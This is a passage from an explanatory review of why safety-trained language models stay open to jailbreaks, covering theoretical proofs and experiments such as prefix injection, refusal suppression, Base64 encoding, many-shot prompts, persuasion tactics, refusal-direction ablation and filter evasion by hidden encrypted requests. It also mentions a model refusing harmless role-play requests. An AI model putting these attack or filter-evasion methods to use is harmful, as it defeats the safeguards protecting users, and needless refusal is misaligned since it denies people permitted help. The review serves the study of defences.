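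1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

In this formula, n is the number of possible answers, h is the number of harmful ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity a equals (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) ÷ √((n − 1)p(1 − p)). The quantity γ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safest part of the space, compared with an even spread.

If there are 1,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, and p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, then a is 0 and Φ(1.58) is about 0.943. If training spread models evenly over the space, so that γ was 1, at least 94% of them would have a jailbreak. But if γ were 18, this lower bound would be negative, so it wouldn't show that any models have a jailbreak. A γ of 18 wouldn't be surprising, because safety training is supposed to concentrate models in the safe region. With more harmful answers, the bound would stay above zero for a much larger γ, but Su and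 colleagues don't estimate γ for any real model.

The theorem also takes as given how far an attacker can move the output probabilities by rewording a prompt. If that is far enough, it is hardly surprising that some rewording produces a jailbreak. The proof doesn't address the harder problem of showing how far a real attacker can move them.

Su and colleagues also proposed a practical improvement based on the reward formula. When training on a harmful prompt, they kept the new model's answers close to those the earlier model gave when the prompt began with a request to follow ethical standards. The added request lowers the earlier model's odds of giving a harmful answer. If it reduced the scam's probability under the earlier model from 0.30 to 0.03, the same reward gap would leave a probability of about 0.00001 after training, and the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts would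 fall from 0.76 to about 0.10.

They tested the change in 2024 on a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. On one set of harmful requests, the average success rate across 11 kinds of attack was 42% after ordinary preference training and 37% after the modified training. On another set, the rate fell from 28% to 21%. A score for general helpfulness also fell, from 6.8 to 6.6. Many attacks still succeeded, as one would expect from a method that only lowers the odds of a jailbreak.

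### How a long prompt can bring out bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain how an attacker might exploit even a very small remainder. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

The weight w is the ill-behaved component's share of the mixture before any prompt. Such a mixture is plausible because the pretraining corpus includes both polite and abusive sources, and the model has to predict both. If safety training makes bad behaviour rare, w is small.

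A prompt changes the weights. Given a prompt s, the odds that the next sentence comes from the ill-behaved component are

w/(1 − w) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s)

This is Bayes' rule. A reader who opens an unfamiliar website and sees four hateful sentences will expect a fifth, even if hateful websites are rare. Similarly, text that the ill-behaved component is much more likely to produce gives that component more weight in predicting what comes next.

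Suppose that w is one in a million and that each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component by e², or about 7.4. After seven sentences, the two components have roughly equal weight. After nine, the ill-behaved one has over 98% of the weight. If better training reduced w to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three or four more sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/w.

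The main theorem makes this precise. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and suppose that the ill-behaved component averages no better than some negative score. Let d be the average amount by which a sentence from that component raises the logarithm of the odds. Then a prompt of

(log(1/w) + log(1/t) + log 4) ÷ d

sentences exists that brings the model's average score within t of that negative score, or below it. With w at one in a million, d = 2 and t = 0.1, this comes to nine sentences.

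They prove similar results for some common defences. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attacker needs a longer prompt, and the extra length is roughly proportional to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's early refusals also count as good text, so the attacker has to outweigh them. If software takes n answers and keeps the best, the attacker's prompt only has to be longer by log n divided by d, which is two or three sentences when n = 100 and d = 2.

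This requires more than a small chance of bad behaviour. The ill-behaved component has to stay bad after every possible prompt, and the two components have to remain distinguishable as the prompt grows, so that new sentences keep shifting the weight between them. Any model's output can be written as a mixture of two components, but they might not meet these conditions.

Safety training could stop a model from behaving like a fixed mixture in which each hostile sentence strengthens the bad component. This training usually adjusts only the model's answers, so a model that has learned to refuse after hostile text may refuse more firmly as that text gets longer.

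Wolf and colleagues tested their account on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They couldn't extract an ill-behaved component from it, so they trained a copy to show bad behaviour and used text from the copy as prompts for the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what they had calculated. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

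The experiment suggests that an attacker who can train a similar model could make such prompts fairly easily. But it measured disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are attitudes a model can express without specialist knowledge.

The estimated d was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model, so safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to pick out. If training reduced w from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million but raised d from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed to make the weights equal would fall from 4.6 to 3.7. Wolf and colleagues left this as a conjecture.

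### Limits on filters outside the model

A developer who can't make the model safe might put a filter around it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can't work for every model. Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they show how to construct an attacker and a model that together defeat every such filter:

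1. A program that writes innocent text uses random bits to choose each token. The attacker runs the same program but replaces the random bits with an encrypted harmful request. Good encryption looks random, so the result looks like any other innocent text.
2. The key to the encryption is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long series of calculations to solve. The puzzle is also hidden in the text.
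3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.
4. The model works out the hidden bits from the choice of tokens, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The puzzle involves squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes. In a small example with the primes 7 and 11, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 16. An attacker who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. The shortcut remains quick with huge primes and a vast number of squarings, but cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another.

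The theorem depends on that belief, as nobody has proved it. Ball and colleagues give further results on other assumptions:

| Filter | What the model must do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter much faster than the model | Solve puzzles hidden in prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Any efficient prompt filter | Share a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
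| Any efficient prompt filter | Publish a key with which the attacker can encrypt requests | Public-key encryption exists |
| Any efficient output filter, even one slower than the model | Hide harmful content in outputs that look safe | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt filter that rewrites prompts | Read a hidden message that survives the rewriting | A watermark for text can survive the same edits |

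In every case the attack works only if the model responds in the way it requires. Ball and colleagues build a model that does so by decoding hidden requests. They admit that it is contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that stole over 60 million dollars.

An ordinary chatbot wouldn't look for encrypted instructions in a harmless-looking paragraph. If an attacker had to explain the decoding in the prompt, the filter could read the explanation too. A more realistic danger is that a strong model understands a code or an obscure language that a small classifier doesn't. The theorem captures this difference in ability, but it can't show how often the difference matters in practice.

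The proof about output filtering also applies only to outputs whose harm no efficient filter can detect, which might include a business plan with a concealed purpose. A filter can still catch a scam message in plain English, because the scam is visible in the text.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters with no access to a model's internal workings can't ensure safety on their own. Their main theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but they question its value, since someone would have to make the filter safe too and could then use it in place of the model. They raise the same objection to Bengio and colleagues' proposal to supervise powerful AI agents with a separate system that only predicts and explains.

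The objection is weaker than the theorem because a filter only has to judge requests and answers, which is a narrower job than doing everything users ask. An attacker also has to get past both the model and the filter, so even an imperfect filter can make attacks much harder.

### Whether attackers can find the inputs

Vassilev (2025) reaches a broader conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result about the limits of formal proof. In the version he uses, every program that checks mathematical statements fails on some truth. He argues that every guardrail likewise fails on some adversarial prompt.

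*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) assumes that neural networks compute analytic functions, which are smooth functions whose values in any small region determine their values everywhere else. Suppose a developer wants a network to match one function exactly on a region of harmful inputs and a different function exactly on a region of harmless ones. If the network matched the first function on the harmful inputs, it would have to match it everywhere, so it couldn't also match the second.

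The theorem's conclusion depends on the word "exactly". The function 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰ˣ) is analytic and never equals 0 or 1, but it is within about two billionths of 0 whenever x is below −1, and equally close to 1 whenever x is above 1. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that comes this close to ideal behaviour on both kinds of input, and such a model would satisfy any developer.

Proofs that some failure must exist also don't show how hard it is to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If only one were a jailbreak, the model would technically be vulnerable, but nobody would find that prompt by guessing. Real attackers do much better than guessing because they copy known methods, use other models to write prompts, and learn from partial successes. How fast they succeed depends on the model and its safeguards, so a developer can make jailbreaks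 much harder to find without making them impossible.

The results closest to real safety training also depend on harmful answers surviving it. Su and colleagues assume this directly, and Wolf and colleagues' result requires the ill-behaved component to keep some weight. The reward formula gives a reason to expect harmful answers to survive, but only those that the earlier model could give with a meaningful probability. That probability might be tiny if developers removed the relevant text before pretraining.

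A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, even a correct recipe that it never learned. If the recipe is 100 tokens long and the model picks each token at random from 100,000, that probability is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. If the weight w is this small and d = 2, the method that Wolf and colleagues describe would need a prompt of nearly 600 sentences, all from a source that already had the recipe. An attacker can draw out an attitude or a skill that the model has, but would have to supply any knowledge it lacks.

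## Experiments on models after safety training

Even with a proof that some jailbreak must exist, researchers need experiments to learn which inputs work and why. They attack models after safety training and compare inputs that succeed with nearly identical ones that fail. The results suggest that most jailbreaks exploit general abilities, such as following instructions and continuing a pattern, in situations that safety training did not cover. They are weaker evidence that harmful web text makes models vulnerable, because models fail in much the same way when the forbidden output is harmless.

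### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, which later researchers often use to classify attacks. One is competing objectives. Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions, and refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a helpful-sounding phrase. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises needless refusals. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in the training text, so the most likely continuation is an answer. In refusal suppression, the user gives style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal.

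The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can read forms of input that its safety training never covered. The main example was Base64, a standard code that rewrites data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude probably learned to read Base64 from web text, but their safety training probably included no requests written in it.

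Wei and colleagues tested 30 kinds of prompt, including the plain request, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all released by April 2023. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so both companies had already had the chance to train against similar ones. They set the models to pick the most probable token each time and judged every answer by hand. These are some of the success rates:

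| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
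| Largest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The altered versions are the best evidence for competing objectives. If an eager opening works by making a refusal unlikely, a neutral greeting should work less well. The eager opening succeeded on seven of the 32 requests (22%) and the greeting on two (6%), but that difference could be chance. Refusal suppression gives stronger evidence, since it succeeded on eight requests and its altered version on none.

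The strongest attacks also worked on new requests. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 write 317 more requests, all of which GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at these requests until they had collected the results. The largest combination of attacks succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

A new ability can make a model vulnerable to new attacks. The role-play prompt worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 97% of the time, more often than on GPT-4. But the Base64 attack succeeded on only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it couldn't read the code and mostly gave muddled replies. GPT-4 could read Base64, so the attack could work on it. Both GPT-4 and Claude still struggled with ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with another, and Wei and colleagues expected that later models might learn to follow it.

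This ties jailbreaks to web training, mainly because web text is so varied. A model trained on a web corpus with no scams or weapon recipes would still learn Base64, Morse code and dozens of languages, and safety training would still have to cover all of them. Removing harmful text could only affect what the model can answer once it has decoded the request.

Developers have blocked many specific attacks. Training against known attacks evidently works, but it carries over poorly to new ones. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the model refused every role-play prompt, even when the request inside was harmless. Other techniques still worked on all 32 requests. In 2026, Ye and colleagues used fake reasoning to get past OpenAI models that, by the company's own figures, resisted ordinary jailbreaks.

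### Many-shot jailbreaking

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. After several pairs of English and French words, for instance, it will translate the next English word into French. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used it to attack safety-trained models. The researchers filled a prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then added the request they wanted answered. The attack had only recently become practical, because the longest prompts that models could take grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023.

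On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. The success rate for harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In a separate test with yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B adopt the bad behaviour.

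The examples did not have to be about the same subject as the final request if they were varied enough. When Anil and colleagues tried to get deceptive content from Claude 2.0, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The examples therefore seem to make the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, while the content of the answer comes from what the model already knows.

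#### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to particular harmful answers, which can reveal a change long before the model actually writes one. For n examples, the results fitted a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

A lower value on the left means a more probable answer. C sets the starting value, α sets how fast each further example lowers it, and K is the floor below which it can't fall. With K = 0, the results form a straight line on log-log axes, where C sets the line's height and α its slope.

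Suppose that C is 20, α is 0.5 and K is 0. One kind of safety training might double C, while another might reduce α to 0.1. Treating each average as if it applied to a single answer gives these probabilities:

| Examples in the prompt | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 40, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.8% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 14% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| 400 | 37% | 14% | under 0.01% |
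| 1,600 | 61% | 37% | under 0.01% |

If C doubles, an attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. That would protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but not one that accepts very long ones. Reducing α protects the model at every length in the table.

Safety training acted like an increase in C. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but each added example still helped the attacker as much as before. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. In tests with up to 30 examples, the line again moved up but did not become flatter.

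A likely reason is that the attack uses the same ability as ordinary in-context learning. Anil and colleagues found power laws on six tests unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logical reasoning. Safety training makes refusal the default, but the model can still learn a new pattern from its prompt, an ability developers want to keep. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, including harmful ones.

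#### Later attempts to flatten the line

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some normal and others containing many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Before this training, 54% to 79% of the model's answers to harmful requests were acceptable under the longest attacks they could fit in the prompt, depending on the set of requests and the judge. Afterwards, 96% to 99% were acceptable. For attacks that taught the model to insult the user, the share rose from 3–4% to 97–100%.

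The model could still learn a harmless number task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. But in paired comparisons of ordinary long conversations, judges preferred the original model's answers.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success partly to training examples in which the attacker replaces the usual role markers with invented labels. They say the model didn't generalise beyond its training set without those examples. But they tested harmful requests only with attacks up to the length used in training, whereas Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as those in training. Llama 3.1 8B could take only 8,192 tokens in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, but they project that an attack on one set of requests would begin to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which many newer models can accept.

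Newer models resist the simplest form of the attack. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples once raised the success rate on Vicuna, an early open model, from 1% to 87%. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, harmful examples in the plain question-and-answer format never worked, but the same content in a different framing succeeded 58% of the time. The model had evidently learned to resist the usual format better than the underlying tendency to continue a pattern.

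*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes an explanation for that pull. To a first approximation, harmful examples in the prompt affect the model's internal processing much like a small amount of harmful fine-tuning, even though the weights stay the same. More examples move the internal representation of the final request further from the region where the model refuses. The paper's defence, which relies on a single demonstration, substantially reduced attack success on open and commercial models.

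Anil and colleagues had also found that a small addition to the prompt could make the attack less effective. Prompts with 205 examples got Claude 2.0 to comply with requests for deceptive content 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt cut this only to 54%, but placing written warnings before and after the prompt cut it to 2%. They did not test how the warnings affected the model's usefulness, or how often an attacker who expected the warnings would succeed.

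### Persuasion tactics

Some jailbreaks need no codes or long prompts. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), a group at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether tactics that persuade people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They took seven tactics from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and, in 28,000 conversations, asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone without the tactic. Overall compliance rose from 33% with the control prompts to 72% with the persuasive ones. According to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, compliance rose from 28% to 67% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

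An insult that the user has asked for does little harm, and GPT-4o mini was not a reasoning model, so the group ran a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, how to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, tactic and prompt version, or 126,000 in total.

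| Tactic | Control | With the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment: an easier, related request comes first | 47% | 83% |
| Unity: the person asking is family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof: other people commonly ask the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority: the person asking is a famous scientist | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity: time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking: the user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
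| Reciprocity: the user has made an effort for the model | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and tactic, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which pilot tests had produced neither constant refusal nor constant compliance, since a tactic can't raise a rate much if it is already near 100%, and a rise from near zero would be hard to detect. The overall rates therefore don't show how often these models help people make drugs.

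The control prompts used the same models and substances and contained no persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the wording. This 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Models seem to be sensitive to wording in general, and persuasion is one of several things that affect compliance.

#### Whether the susceptibility comes from human text

Meincke and colleagues don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they think the most plausible explanation is that models learn to respond to it from human text, in which people repeatedly defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. Training on human feedback could strengthen these habits, because raters tend to reward polite and cooperative answers.

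The experiments can't test this account because every model in them was trained on human text and then trained further. Comparing base models with their finished versions, or training models on text with fewer examples of deference, would help.

Some of the tactics also have simpler explanations. The commitment prompt, which had the largest effect, contained an earlier exchange in which the model had answered a similar request. This resembles a many-shot attack with one example, and a model can continue a pattern without having learned anything about how people keep commitments. Excluding commitment lowers the average rise from 16 points to about 12. Social proof may work partly because it changes the apparent facts. If chemistry students commonly discuss a synthesis in class, explaining it may be less risky, so a careful person might also be more willing to help.

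The account is still plausible for authority and unity, since a model could hardly learn who is famous or how relatives are expected to treat each other except from human writing. But it learns this from ordinary text, such as novels, letters and workplace advice, which is full of people who trust experts and help their relatives. If that text is the source of the weakness, filtering hate speech and weapon recipes from the training data would not remove it.

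### Measurements inside the models

Researchers who see only a model's outputs have to guess why jailbreaks work from which prompts succeed. With an open model, they can also examine the probabilities and activations behind each answer.

In their 2024 work on shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues measured how far into an answer safety training reaches. They compared the token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of their base models at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens, which would explain why prefix injection works.

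The Base64 results suggest that the suppression in GPT-4 extended somewhat beyond the opening words of an answer. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time and encoding only the answer 6%, but encoding both succeeded 34% of the time. If only the opening words mattered, hiding the rest of the answer should have made less difference. Wei and colleagues concluded that the part of an answer already written helps determine whether the model refuses.

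#### A direction for refusal

A model's activations at each token form a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If they average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other, they get a direction that roughly separates the two kinds of request.

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. When they removed the part of the activations along that direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. This requires access to the model's internals, so a chatbot user can't do it. But the result is good evidence that refusal in the models they studied was a mechanism fairly separate from the models' knowledge, and could fail while that knowledge remained.

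Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year about toxic language. They found that direct preference optimisation had taught a model to bypass the internal patterns that produce toxic text, but had not erased them. When they shifted the activations back, the model produced toxic text again. Ackerman and Panickssery note that adversarial fine-tuning can also undo safety training.

These results support one part of the common explanation, that later training suppresses behaviour without removing it. They don't show where the behaviour came from or how much of it depended on harmful pages.

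#### What different jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) asked whether jailbreaks that look very different affect a model in the same way. They tested 25 types of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues, with 352 harmful prompts on four open models of between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. For each effective type, they subtracted the model's activations on the plain requests from its activations on the same requests with the jailbreak added. They called the average difference a jailbreak vector.

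The vectors for different types of jailbreak mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and random vectors in so many dimensions would score close to 0. The jailbreaks therefore had something in common, although one might be a poem and another a computed string of nonsense.

Ball and colleagues then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted a vector from the model's activations as it answered. They used vectors from the same type of jailbreak and from other types. On Qwen1.5 14B, this stopped nearly all of the attacks, whichever vector they used. On the other three models, 0% to 14% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the vector. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size instead, 57% to 71% still succeeded, so the effect did not come only from disrupting the model.

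They also tested one explanation for the common element, which is that a jailbreak might weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, so the model never starts to refuse. To measure this signal, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one in mostly the same words, and took the average difference in activations between the two versions. Effective jailbreaks did lower the signal in most of the models.

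But the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most weren't clearly the most effective, which is some evidence against the theory that a lower signal is the main reason jailbreaks work. Zou and colleagues also found in 2023 that the Vicuna model could still distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones during successful attacks, though they tested only two types of jailbreak.

A signal of harm is also hard to separate from a decision to refuse. Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the end of the instruction, where, according to Arditi and colleagues, the activations already encode whether the model will refuse. A low harm reading there could be a result of the jailbreak's success rather than its cause, so they repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole prompt. The probes that Ye and colleagues built in 2026 suggest that attacks can also distort the model's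 signal for who wrote each piece of text. A successful jailbreak may well act on several signals, in proportions that vary with the attack.

### When the forbidden word is "purple"

The strongest evidence against blaming jailbreaks on harmful web text is the Purple Problem, an experiment that used no harmful text. Kim and colleagues tried to stop three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, from ever writing the word "purple".

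They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word, on topics such as history, sport and fairy tales, and kept 285 for the final test. They trained each model with direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, favouring the answer without the word. The models learned the rule well. When asked what red and blue make when mixed, one model described a colour between the two.

Kim and colleagues then attacked the models with computed suffixes. To find a suffix, software with access to a model's weights searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a question, makes the model likely to begin its answer with a chosen word. The researchers next trained the models on questions with such suffixes attached and computed new suffixes against the retrained models.

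| Stage | Share of answers without "purple" |
|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary questions | 11–15% |
| After training, ordinary questions | 100% |
| After training, questions with computed suffixes | at most 3.5% |
| After training on suffixes, unseen suffixes computed earlier | 100% |
| After training on suffixes, suffixes computed against the new model | 0–9% |

Other defences failed in the same way. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each question before it reached the model removed almost all the effect of the suffixes, until Kim and colleagues designed an attack that took the paraphrasing into account. Training on more questions didn't solve the problem either.

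The training did make attacks require longer suffixes and more computation. At first, an attack on one model succeeded with a suffix of 20 tokens and 100 steps. After the model learned the rule, the attack needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps, and after training on suffixes it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. The attackers had the model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. But Kim and colleagues point out that attacks developed on one model often work on others.

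A simple program outside the model solved the problem by searching each answer for the word "purple" and withholding any that contained it, however the attacker had obtained the answer. This works only because a program can apply the rule perfectly.

#### What the experiment rules out

Models that had learned to avoid the harmless word "purple" failed in much the same way as models fail on dangerous requests. A model can therefore be open to jailbreaks without having read anything harmful, so harmful web text can't be the whole cause.

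The experiment is compatible with a broader version of the theory. The models had learned "purple" in pretraining, and later training made the word unlikely without removing it. The attack seems to depend on the model already being able to produce the forbidden output, whether or not that output is harmful. But a single common word is about the easiest thing to extract from a model. A working recipe for a poison requires hundreds of correct tokens and specialist knowledge, so success with "purple" doesn't show that a suffix could extract the recipe.

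*Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) shows the same weakness in a numerical experiment that involves even less language. The experiment used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicted the values of polynomial functions from examples. Researchers fine-tuned it to keep its predictions below a threshold. When they filled its prompt with examples above the threshold, its predictions exceeded the threshold more often, and longer prompts made this more likely. This is a small-scale version of many-shot jailbreaking, with the threshold in place of a ban on harmful answers.

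The subject of the harm also seems to matter less than one might expect. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested models from 24 providers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,622 prompts in 12 categories. They used a model's answers in one category to predict how often attacks in another would succeed on it, and their predictions were more accurate than guessing the average for all models. Harmless prompts predicted this about as well as a typical harmful category did. If each weakness came from a particular kind of harmful text, results on one subject should have been a poor guide to results on another. The pattern fits better with general differences in how thoroughly developers train their models to refuse.

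### Comparison with image classifiers

Computed suffixes resemble adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool an image classifier, a neural network that assigns labels to pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give a picture a completely wrong label. Adversarial examples work on classifiers trained only on photographs of animals and household objects.

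Many small changes to a picture can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A colour picture 224 pixels on each side consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight and chooses a label according to the sum. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, and an attacker moves every number by 0.01 in whichever direction favours the wrong label, the sum changes by about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by only about 0.04. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they too can be very sensitive to many small changes chosen to work together.

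A suffix attack is a similar search over tokens instead of pixels. Kim and colleagues borrowed the idea of training on attacks from work on images, where it had some success. In their experiment, this training protected the models only against suffixes the researchers had already computed and others made the same way. This family of jailbreaks therefore seems to be an example of a general weakness of neural networks, and better selection of web text is unlikely to fix it.

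The comparison with adversarial examples fits other jailbreaks less well. Wei and colleagues point out that an adversarial example causes a classifier to make a mistake, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it has. A Base64 request works because the model decodes it correctly, and a many-shot prompt works because the model recognizes the pattern. Many jailbreaks also work on almost any request and make sense to a human reader.

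An attacker can get a classifier to label a cat as a lorry even if the picture contains nothing like a lorry, but can't get instructions for a nerve agent from a language model that is unable to produce them. The language models in these experiments had all finished pretraining before they were attacked, so the experiments can't show how a model would respond if it had never learned what the attacker wanted.

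## Experiments that change the training data

A model may fail to give a harmful answer because it never learned what the answer requires, or because safety training has made it more likely to refuse than to write an answer it could produce. A jailbreak can overcome the refusal, but if the model never learned the necessary material, the jailbreak can at most produce a confident, useless answer.

O'Brien, who led a project to train similar models on different text, argues that refusal training leaves unsafe knowledge in a model's weights. If so, an attacker should be able to extract little of that knowledge from a model trained without dangerous text, though the model might be just as likely to attempt an answer.

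### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and worked instructions. The researchers trained one model on all of this data, and for the others they filtered out text about biology that might help someone build a weapon.

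They used the word list and classifier described earlier. A language model extracted the list's 6,178 terms from about 15,000 papers on risky subjects. The strong filter removed everything the list flagged. The weak filter did the same with the web text, but let the classifier overrule the list in the last 50 billion tokens. On a varied set of test documents, the word list caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but 56% of everything it flagged was harmless. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

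To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing should get 25% right, but always choosing the longest option gets 46%. For 405 of the questions, three other language models all picked the right answer from the options alone. The researchers dropped those questions, leaving 868.

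They also ran a version with 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options together. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts it for length, and selects the answer with the highest adjusted probability.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
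| General knowledge (MMLU, a broad exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were shown, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above it, so filtering removed about half of the measured knowledge. Filtering removed nearly all of that knowledge when the options were hidden. The filtered models' remaining advantage over chance on the multiple-choice version may come partly from skill at comparing options rather than knowledge of biology. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

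However, the unfiltered model had learned little biology. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training data once it answered half of the full WMDP-Bio set correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 65% with the answer options shown and 46% with them hidden. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a weak model from learning a modest amount of biology, an easier task than keeping a stronger model from learning much more.

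#### Attempts to put the knowledge back

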